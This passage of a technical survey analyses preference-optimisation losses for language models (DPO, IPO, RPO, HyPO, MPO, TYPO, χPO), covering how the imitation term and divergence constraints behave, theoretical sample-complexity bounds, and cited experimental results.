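Too large a weight on the imitation term could hurt in two ways. The policy may copy preferred responses that are worse than its own, and the imitation term may dominate the preference term, so that the margin between preferred and rejected responses stops growing while the model still ranks many pairs wrongly. Both effects follow from the loss, but there is little direct evidence of either.

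*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* comes closest among recent work. It reports that Qwen3.5-4B lost capability on some tasks and not on others under its combined recipe. The preferred responses were long analytical answers of roughly 190 to 226 words, and training ran for 180 steps of eight pairs. The paper describes the imitation term as an anchor for the preferred response's likelihood. A strong imitation term on such data would teach the model to write long analyses, which might hurt on tasks that need a brief answer. But the headline result does not identify the term as the cause of the lost capability, because the recipe also includes an earlier SFT stage and the preference loss.

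Other results suggest the opposite or show little effect. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a model trained with DPO plus SFT beat its own reference model on all seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, by 3.88 points on average. This comparison shows no loss of capability, but it cannot separate the SFT term's effect from DPO's. The half-point drop on GSM8K that Cho and colleagues saw with DPO plus NLL could easily be due to chance. In video generation, *Reg-DPO* (2025) found that the model kept improving as the weight of the SFT term rose, although the default setting still limits the weight so that the term does not overwhelm preference learning.

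In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering the preference pairs worked better than adding an SFT term. When the pairs cause the problem, an imitation term may prevent the damage but still leave the model worse than better-chosen pairs would have.

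## What does the divergence constraint hold in place?

The imitation term raises the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. Preserving whatever else the model could do before training depends on the divergence constraint. In DPO's derivation, that constraint is a KL penalty averaged over the policy's own responses, so it covers every response the policy begins to produce. But the DPO loss uses the reference model only on the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, and it has no term for prompts that appear in no pair.

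### How far does the penalty reach?

The DPO loss does not change when the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same factor. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) concludes from this that the loss fails to enforce the KL penalty.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves with a counterexample that learning the rewards more accurately does not solve the problem. The reference model produces only two of three possible responses. Suppose DPO has learned the rewards of those two almost perfectly, but each is 0.01 too low. At $\beta = 0.1$, this error makes each response $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, times as likely as in the best policy. The remaining 9.5% of the probability can go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The DPO loss does not change, because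 the two errors cancel.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so the KL divergence from it stays finite but can still be large. If the reference model gave the third response a log-probability of −50, the 9.5% probability that leaked to that response would add about 4.5 to the divergence.

Classic RLHF avoids this problem because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most $2R$, and each unit of KL divergence subtracts $\beta$ from the objective. The best policy's divergence therefore cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a reference model that covers every response any policy might give, while for RLHF it only needs to cover policies within that divergence.

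Changing the probabilities of responses outside the preference pairs can improve a policy, because the best response may be one that nobody rated. In another example from Song and colleagues, a model scores three responses by two features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and starts by giving each a probability of one third. Suppose the first response is the best but is missing from the data, which contain only one pair, with the second response preferred to the third. Training then raises the weight of the first feature and lowers that of the second. A change of 1 in each weight moves the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The policy has improved because the best response is now more likely, even though the preferred response in the pair has lost probability. A constraint strict enough to stop all changes outside the pairs would also have prevented this improvement.

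### When one response always wins

The constraint can also fail on the preference pairs themselves. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair of responses where people always prefer the same one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their rewards must be infinite for the win probability to be exactly one. The best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an infinite gap makes the losing response's probability zero for any $\beta$.

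Small datasets make unanimous labels common. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, three labellers will all choose A about half the time, and ten will all choose A about 11% of the time. With one label per pair, as in some public datasets, every pair looks unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, whereas IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed one. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with $\beta$ for their $\tau$, the loss on a pair is

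$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = (u_w - v_w) - (u_l - v_l)$$

Here $h$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, so DPO's margin is $\beta h$. IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The worked pair from earlier, with log-ratios of −2 and −8, has a gap of 6. DPO would keep widening that gap, while IPO would narrow it to 5.

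If many people labelled the same pair and a share $q$ of them chose the first response, the lowest loss would fall at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for DPO and at $h = \frac{2q-1}{2\beta}$ for IPO. At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives:

| Share choosing the first response | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

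When a pair has only one label, both IPO and DPO treat an 80% preference as a 100% one. This raises IPO's target from 3 to 5 and leaves DPO with no finite target.

The DPO column describes the outcome of unlimited training. Developers stop long before that, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping limits the damage. They also explain why classic RLHF seems less affected. Its developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits unanimous labels and never outputs the infinite rewards that would fit them best. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

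IPO limits the gap but not the two probabilities used to compute it. In the example with responses a, b and c, a policy that assigns them probabilities of 0.497, 0.003 and 0.5 has a gap of 5 and an IPO loss of zero, although it produces c, the worst response, half the time. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection, and Song and colleagues prove that IPO's KL divergence can be unbounded in the same way as DPO's.

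### Does β change only the size of a step?

Liu and colleagues claim that $\beta$ changes only the size of a step, which is true for one pair but not for a batch. Each pair's gradient difference $g_w - g_l$ is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the pair's gap, so changing $\beta$ rescales pairs with different gaps by different factors.

*Example: two pairs have gradient differences of equal length, at right angles to each other. The first pair has a gap of 0 and the second a gap of 20.*

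| β | Second pair's weight relative to the first | Angle between the combined step and the first pair's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 42° |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 13° |
| 1 | below 0.0001 | 0° |

A change of direction this large can reverse the effect on other responses. Suppose a step on the first pair raises the log-probability of some unrated response by 1, and an equally weighted step on the second pair lowers it by 2. The combined step lowers that log-probability by 0.8 at $\beta = 0.01$ and raises it by about 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

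Even so, tuning $\beta$ cannot replace the imitation term, because every pair still contributes only a multiple of $g_w - g_l$.

The overall scale of the gradients may matter little in practice, because optimisers such as AdamW divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels any factor common to all gradients. The more important effect of $\beta$ is on how soon a pair's influence on training fades. DPO's push falls to 2% of its initial strength when $\beta h$ reaches about 4.6, which takes a gap $h$ of 46 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.9 at $\beta = 5$.

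### Constraining the policy where there are no pairs

The most direct repair is to put the KL penalty back. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO (unrelated to Hybrid-DPO, which has the same abbreviation). Each training step first computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of pairs. The current policy then generates responses to prompts from the dataset, and the algorithm compares their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The update lowers the probability of responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, in proportion to the log-ratio. The method needs no labels for these responses and no reward model, but generating text at every step makes it slower than DPO.

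Song and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using two small Pythia models and three runs per setting. They measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Training | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

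The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had drifted from the reference model by at least 1.3 per token on average. The explicit penalty cut the total drift by 29% for that model and by 40% for the smaller one, and both models' summaries improved. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five epochs instead of one, the hybrid method again kept it closer to the reference model. They report that full reinforcement learning still achieves higher win rates on this task.

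They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas the hybrid method left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after hybrid training. GSM8K accuracy was 74.9% before training, 73.6% after DPO and 73.8% after hybrid training. These scores are too close to show whether the penalty protects a skill that the chat data do not cover.

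Jiang and colleagues avoid sampling by constraining the policy with text that developers already have. Their Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = -\sigma(u_w - u_l) - \lambda_{\mathrm{SFT}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda_{\mathrm{pre}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pre}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The second term repeats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the data that produced the reference model, and the third repeats pre-training. Because the reference model learned to match its SFT data, imitating those data again should keep the policy near the reference model without holding a second model in memory. This replaces the original reverse KL penalty with a forward one, which only weakly discourages new kinds of response. It also requires the SFT and pre-training data, which the developers of many open-weight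 models do not publish.

MPO's preference term provides almost no training on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. Its gradient is proportional to $\sigma(u_w - u_l)\,\sigma(u_l - u_w)$, which is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.00005 when their log-probabilities differ by 10 in either direction.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different reason to look beyond the preference pairs. They prove that a loss based only on the difference between two log-ratios, such as DPO or IPO, cannot improve the policy where the reference model is poor without also changing it where the reference model is already ideal, meaning that it reflects the spread of human preferences.

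*Example: on two prompts, 80% of people prefer response A to response B. The reference model gives A a probability of 80% on the first prompt and 20% on the second.*

With many labels, DPO multiplies the odds of A by $4^{1/\beta}$ on both prompts. Correcting A's probability to 80% on the second prompt requires $\beta = 0.5$, which multiplies the odds by 16. The same factor raises A on the first prompt from 80% to 98.5%. Developers who want the most popular answer every time would welcome that change, which is a loss only for those who want the model's answers to stay as varied as people's preferences.

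Hu and colleagues' alternative loss, TYPO, includes an unsupervised term that can use prompts without preference labels. They support their claims about its properties with simulations. The table compares how each approach could use unlabelled prompts from the target task.

| Objective | What the constraint applies to | Can it use unlabelled target prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | responses in the pairs | no |
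| Hybrid Preference Optimization | the policy's own responses | yes, although the experiments drew prompts from the preference data |
| RPO, imitating the initial model | the initial model's responses | yes, once the initial model has answered the prompts |
| MPO | SFT answers and pre-training text | not prompts alone; it needs responses or running text |
| TYPO | unlabelled prompts, through its unsupervised term | yes |

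The RPO row follows from Liu and colleagues' formula, in which the imitation term's prompts come from the distribution on which people will judge the policy. In their experiments, however, the term used the preferred responses from the preference pairs, so it could not protect behaviour on other prompts. Constraints of this kind can only preserve the reference model's behaviour on the target task. If training on the pairs would have improved performance on that task, they also limit that improvement.

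### A stronger constraint for noisy pairs

A recent experiment shows how much the choice of $\beta$ can matter. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) asked whether a model can learn from problems it already solves every time. They gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base chains of additions and subtractions and kept the problems it solved in all eight attempts. The model compared its own correct solutions two at a time. The solution with the most wins became the preferred response, and the one with the fewest became the rejected response.

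Hiss and colleagues trained on easy sums and tested on 200 harder ones. In the table, pass@1 is the share of individual attempts that succeed, and pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. All the DPO runs used the same learning rate and lasted four epochs.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 14.62% | 51.00% |
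| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.00% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.00% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.00% |

With β at the common setting of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. With β at 5, it raised accuracy by about three points, leaving it one point below SFT. That gap is within the sampling error of a 200-problem test, and DPO was slightly ahead on pass@8. The best result came at 5, the largest value tested, so a higher value might have done better.

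Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a large $\beta$ to noisy labels. The model's rankings of its own solutions had an average rank correlation of only 0.15 with those of the much larger Qwen3-30B. If two solutions are equally good, a label preferring one should not change the model. DPO instead treats the label as certain and widens the gap between the solutions until the gradient fades, which at $\beta = 0.1$ allows a very large change in favour of an arbitrary winner. At $\beta = 5$, the gradient fades after a gap of about 1, so a wrong label can do less damage.

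SFT is less vulnerable to this kind of noise because every solution in the data is correct. If the label favours the wrong one of two solutions, SFT still teaches correct arithmetic, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of a correct solution.

The sweep does not show that noise was the cause, because four epochs at a low $\beta$ could also overfit clean pairs. But other runs by Hiss and colleagues suggest that label quality matters. When they paired correct with incorrect solutions to hard sums, DPO reached 29.6% with randomly chosen solutions and 34.9% when the model's own judgments guided the choice. Those runs also used harder problems, so label quality was not the only difference.

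### What do reference-free objectives give up?

CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF use no reference model, so their losses are the same whether a response was always improbable or training has just made it so. Only the imitation term constrains the policy. If its training text comes from preference pairs for another task, no part of the loss depends on the model's earlier behaviour on the target task.

Hiss and colleagues compared DPO with σ-RRHF, a reference-free objective that combines a ranking loss over all eight solutions with an SFT loss on the top-ranked one. They trained the model with each objective on GSM8K problems it already solved every time, and ranked the solutions in four ways. One of these, inverse entropy, favours solutions in which the model was more certain of each token. Before training, the model scored 67.8%.

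| Source of the ranking | DPO | σ-RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Inverse entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's own judgments | 69.3% | 55.4% |

DPO scored higher than σ-RRHF with every ranking, but the difference was largest when the ranking was bad. Training on random labels left DPO's score unchanged and lowered σ-RRHF's by three points. Training on the model's own judgments, which tended to contradict the stronger judge's on these problems, lowered σ-RRHF's score by twelve points. Hiss and colleagues think DPO's implicit KL constraint may explain the difference. They also point out that σ-RRHF fits the whole ranking while DPO uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, so σ-RRHF learns more of a bad judge's errors.

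The order reversed on the arithmetic sums. Trained on the same easy problems as in the $\beta$ sweep, σ-RRHF reached 18.8% accuracy with the model's own judgments and 22.4% with inverse entropy, compared with 13.6% and 13.9% for DPO. A reference-free objective can do better, at least on a narrow task where every solution follows similar steps. But it depends heavily on its imitation term. When Hiss and colleagues removed that term in a run on the hard sums, accuracy fell from 39.8% to 6.7%, below the untrained model's 10.6%.

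## What does theory promise for few pairs or new prompts?

Liu and colleagues derived RPO's imitation term from a worst-case argument about the reward. The derivation also gives an upper bound on how much less true reward the trained policy can earn than a comparison policy, such as the best one. The bound depends on the number of pairs $N$, on how well they cover the comparison policy's responses and, in an extended version, on how far the target prompts differ from the training prompts.

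### Deriving RPO

**Step 1: choose the policy that does best against its worst reward.** Many different reward functions fit a small set of pairs about equally well. RPO's starting point judges each policy by the least favourable of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

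Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from the baseline policy, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward functions. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to the pairs. Minimising over $r$ favours rewards under which the policy does badly compared with the baseline, while $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ penalises rewards that contradict the labels. The objective subtracts the baseline's reward because pairs carry information only about differences in reward.

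In the earlier example, a beat b and nobody rated c. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline always gives a. A policy that gives a and c half the time each can earn 0.5 less than the baseline on average, because the label is compatible with a reward of 1 for a and 0 for c. Always giving a matches the baseline whatever the rewards are, so the worst-case criterion selects it if we ignore the KL penalty.

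**The second step swaps the maximum and the minimum.** The original objective is hard to optimise because each candidate policy requires its own search for the worst reward. Liu and colleagues put the search over rewards on the outside and the search over policies on the inside. This swap can change the solution unless the class of rewards meets a condition described below.

**Step 3: solve for the policy.** For a fixed reward, the inner problem is now the one from DPO's derivation, reward minus a KL penalty. Its solution $\pi_r$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the best achievable value is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

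$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-r(x,y') + \beta \log Z_r(x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

**Step 4: substitute the log-ratio.** As in DPO, $r(x,y') = \beta \log \big(\pi_r(y' \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z_r(x)$. The normaliser cancels, and the reference model's part is a constant that training cannot change. The same substitution turns $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ into the DPO loss, which gives

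$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

The reward penalty becomes an imitation loss on the baseline's responses. Only relative rewards matter, so lowering the reward of the policy's responses has the same effect as raising the reward of the baseline's. When the reward is written as a log-ratio, raising a response's reward relative to the others means making that response more probable.

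### What has to be true

The guarantee for RPO rests on five assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal{R}$.
- Every reward in the class lies between 0 and a known bound $R$.
- A finite number of reward functions can approximate the whole class closely.
- The pairs cover the comparison policy, in a sense made exact below.
- The class is compact and "convex-like". For any two rewards in it, some third reward must do at least as well as their weighted average in the objective, whatever the policy. A class that contains the average of any two of its members meets the second condition.

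The guarantee also applies to the exact solution of the objective, whereas real training stops somewhere short of it.

Liu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient that compares two kinds of error. Write $\Delta_r = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ for the difference in reward between two responses, and $\Delta_\star$ for the true difference. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparison, baseline}}\big[\Delta_\star - \Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{dataset}}\big[(\Delta_\star - \Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}$$

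The numerator is the average error on pairs where the comparison policy writes one response and the baseline writes the other. The denominator is the typical error on the pairs in the dataset. If $C$ is 10, a reward function with a typical error of 0.01 on the dataset could have an average error of 0.1 on pairs from the comparison policy and the baseline.

*Example: 99% of the pairs compare a with b, and 1% compare c with b. The baseline always gives b.*

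For a comparison policy that always gives a, $C$ is about 1. For a policy that always gives c, $C$ is 10, because an error in c's reward affects only one pair in a hundred. If c appeared in no pair and the class did not constrain its reward, $C$ would be infinite.

### The bound in numbers

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota}{4\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{\sqrt{N}}$$

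where $\pi$ is the comparison policy. The factor $\iota$ measures the complexity of the reward class. It is the square root of $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class.

Take $R = 1$, $C = 1$, $\iota = 3$ and no KL cost. The bound is then about $51/\sqrt{N}$. The gap cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound carries no information until $N$ reaches roughly 2,600. These settings are generous. A complexity factor of 3 corresponds to about 400 reward functions at 95% confidence, and a KL cost of zero means that the comparison policy is the reference model itself. Changing one setting at a time raises the threshold:

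| Setting | Pairs needed before the bound is informative |
|---|---|
| $R = 1$, $C = 1$, $\iota = 3$, no KL cost | 2,600 |
| KL cost of 10 | 3,700 |
| $C = 3$ | 65,000 |
| $\iota = 32$ | 290,000 |
| $R = 3$ | 300,000 |

In the last row, rewards range up to 3, so the gap can be larger. This is more realistic than the first row, because at $R = 1$ people would prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time, compared with 95% at $R = 3$.

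The thresholds are rough because the constants in the proof are not tight. For $R = 1$, the proof uses 0.072 as a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope, but the true minimum on the relevant range is 0.197. Correcting that alone would cut the first threshold from 2,600 pairs to about 350. Another step, which compares two measures of distance between distributions, is off by a factor of two in the other direction, and correcting both would give a threshold of about 700. The rate at which the bound shrinks is more informative than the constants. Halving the bound takes four times as many pairs.

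### More imitation when pairs are few

The theorem also prescribes the weights. It sets $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and makes $\eta$ proportional to $\iota/\sqrt{N}$, so the imitation weight $\eta\beta$ shrinks as $1/N$, up to logarithms. Part of that decline comes from $\beta$, which also scales the DPO term. At the start of training, the imitation term's push on the preferred response is $2\eta$ times DPO's, and this ratio shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $R = 1$ and $\iota = 3$:

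| Pairs | Bound on the gap | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Imitation push relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 21% |
| 2,600 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 4% |
| 7,000 | 0.61 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 2.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.9% |

In theory, then, small datasets should get both a stronger KL penalty and relatively more imitation. This makes sense because more reward functions fit a small dataset, including worse ones. But the weights come from minimising a bound that is uninformative at 100 pairs, so the 21% is useful only as a guide to which way to try adjusting them.

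Liu and colleagues used $\eta = 0.005$ for both of their chat datasets, whose sizes roughly match the table's last two rows. The theorem would make $\eta$ about three times larger for the smaller dataset than for the larger one. The value in the table's last row is close to 0.005 only by coincidence, because it depends on an assumed complexity factor.

### New prompts

Corollary 5.8 extends the guarantee to prompts drawn from a new distribution $d_1$ instead of the training distribution $d_0$. The error grows with the largest ratio between the two frequencies:

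$$\text{gap on new prompts} \;\le\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{C_\infty}{\sqrt{N}}\right), \qquad C_\infty = \sup_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}$$

The comparison policy here is the best one for every prompt, so the trained policy's shortfall is not negative on any prompt. If each prompt gets at most $C_\infty$ times its old weight, the average shortfall is therefore at most $C_\infty$ times its old value.

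*Example: 10% of the training prompts are mathematics problems and the rest are chat. The target consists only of mathematics problems, with the same mix of topics.*

The ratio is 10, so a bound of $51/\sqrt{N}$ becomes $510/\sqrt{N}$ and the threshold rises from 2,600 pairs to about 260,000. This is too pessimistic, because if the developer threw away the chat pairs, the original theorem would apply to the mathematics pairs alone, and 26,000 pairs in total would include the required 2,600. Using only the worst ratio keeps the corollary simple but makes it a poor guide to how many pairs a developer needs.

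If the training data contain no mathematics, the ratio is infinite and the corollary gives no guarantee. The same applies to any truly off-task pairs, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

Theorem 5.3 allows a narrow exception. Its coverage coefficient $C$ depends on errors in reward, so it can stay finite on prompts that the data lack if every reward function that fits the training pairs is also right on the new prompts. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and brevity, with the same weights for every task. Chat pairs that vary in both qualities would then show how much correctness counts in mathematics. $C$ would be about 10 if the chat pairs varied a tenth as much in correctness as the mathematics answers do, and infinite if they did not vary in correctness at all. The theorem also assumes that the imitation term uses target prompts, which the usual recipe does not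 do.

#### Did the benchmarks overlap with the training prompts?

Liu and colleagues checked the corollary's condition for their two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, found the two directions that capture most of the training prompts' spread, and plotted every prompt along them. The benchmark prompts overlapped with the training prompts, so they concluded that the condition approximately holds.

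The plot is weak evidence, because two sets of prompts can overlap on two axes and differ on the other 1,534. Suppose that each of the 1,536 numbers varies independently, and that the benchmark prompts average a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the training prompts on each. The best possible classifier would tell a benchmark prompt from a training prompt 53% of the time using two of the numbers, and 97.5% of the time using all of them. The choice of axes makes this worse, because it ignores any direction in which the training prompts hardly vary, even if the benchmark prompts lie far from them in that direction.

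The corollary also requires a bound on the ratio of frequencies. Overlapping clouds of points do not establish one, because a region may hold many benchmark prompts and only a handful of training prompts. A better check would be to train a classifier on the full embeddings to separate target prompts from training prompts, then use the classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate the ratio for each prompt.

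### Does the guarantee survive in a real network?

The swap in step 2 needs a convex-like class of rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that linear reward models qualify, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because no network of that size may be able to produce the average of two others' outputs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the guarantee for DPO plus imitation can fail without this condition.

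A simplified form of their counterexample has one prompt, four responses and 1,000 pairs generated by the reference model. One response is safe, with a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two are rare, with a probability of 0.05% each. One of these is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, with a reward of 0. The fourth is common and also worthless. The class contains only two reward functions, and each gives the reward of 1 to a different rare response.

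There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any pair. The data then cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Neither can the imitation term, because the two resulting policies give equal probability to every response that the data contain. If the tie goes the wrong way, the results at $\beta = 0.05$ are as follows:

| Policy | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Average true reward |
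|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO, with or without imitation | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO, described below | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| RPO, if the class also contains averages | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

The last row shows the effect of making the reward class convex, which adds the average of the two reward functions. This average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. It fits the labels equally well and leads to a policy that nearly always gives the safe response, so the imitation term strongly favours it. The term now works as intended in the theory because the class includes a cautious option.

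A larger $\beta$ would make the policy less extreme, but that does not solve the problem in Huang and colleagues' full version, which has two prompts. With a larger $\beta$, the gap may shrink no faster than $1/\log N$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. At that rate, halving the gap from its level at 1,000 pairs would take a million pairs.

The counterexample refutes a general guarantee for DPO plus imitation, but it does not show that the method usually fails, because it relies on a class of only two functions and an unlucky tie. A large network can probably come close to the average of two reward functions on the prompts that matter, though neither group proves this.

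### Changing the divergence instead

Huang and colleagues obtain their own guarantee without imitation. Their χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) adds a χ² divergence to the KL divergence in DPO's derivation:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The KL divergence charges the policy for the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the χ² divergence in effect charges for the ratio itself. If a response becomes 50 times as likely, the charges are 3.9 and 50. In the loss, with $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for each response, the only changes are an extra ratio beside each logarithm and a limit on the size of the margin:

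$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta(\rho_w + \log \rho_w) - \beta(\rho_l + \log \rho_l)\big]\Big)$$

The clip keeps the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$. For a reward range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Adding the χ² term lowers this maximum to about 11 times, up to a constant factor. Both policies in the counterexample follow the same mistaken reward, but χPO's policy cannot give high probability to a response that the reference model almost never gives.

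Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, $C$, is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the responses of the comparison policy $\pi$. With $n$ preference pairs, their bound on the gap is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, provided that $\beta$ suits the comparison policy. The data need to cover only the comparison policy, a condition known as single-policy concentrability, whereas DPO needs data that cover every possible policy.

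| | RPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the protection | imitation of a baseline | χ² divergence |
| Convex-like rewards | required | not required |
| Author of the responses in the pairs | any source that covers the comparison policy and baseline | the reference model |
| Prompts | may shift, if the frequency ratio is bounded | same distribution in training and use |

χPO's guarantee has demanding assumptions of its own. The implicit rewards must be bounded for all responses, including those outside the pairs, and the clip acts only on the pairs. The coefficient can also be enormous for long texts. If a comparison policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

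χPO's loss alone does little to stop both responses from becoming less likely together. For the worked pair with log-ratios of −2 and −8, χPO's loss is 0.43 and DPO's is 0.44. The losses are close because the ratios χPO adds are tiny when both responses have become unlikely.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

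| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, χPO and DPO perform about equally well. χPO degrades much less when training repeats the data or uses a weak penalty. Developers with few pairs often make several passes, so the result matters to them, but the experiment did not reduce the number of pairs. It also did not test DPO with an imitation term, so it does not show whether χPO or the imitation term protects better.

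### Theory since 2025

Later work proves a faster rate when policies are scored by reward minus the KL penalty, rather than by reward alone as in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that the gap in this score can shrink as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that it is necessary and sufficient for the data to cover the comparison policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) contrasts this requirement with older assumptions that the data cover every policy, which typically involve a much larger coefficient.

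*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives the same rate for forward-KL regularisation. Of the new results, this is the closest to an imitation term, which also minimises a forward KL divergence. But the algorithm also uses explicit pessimism about uncertain rewards, so the result does not transfer to a plain sum of the DPO and imitation losses.

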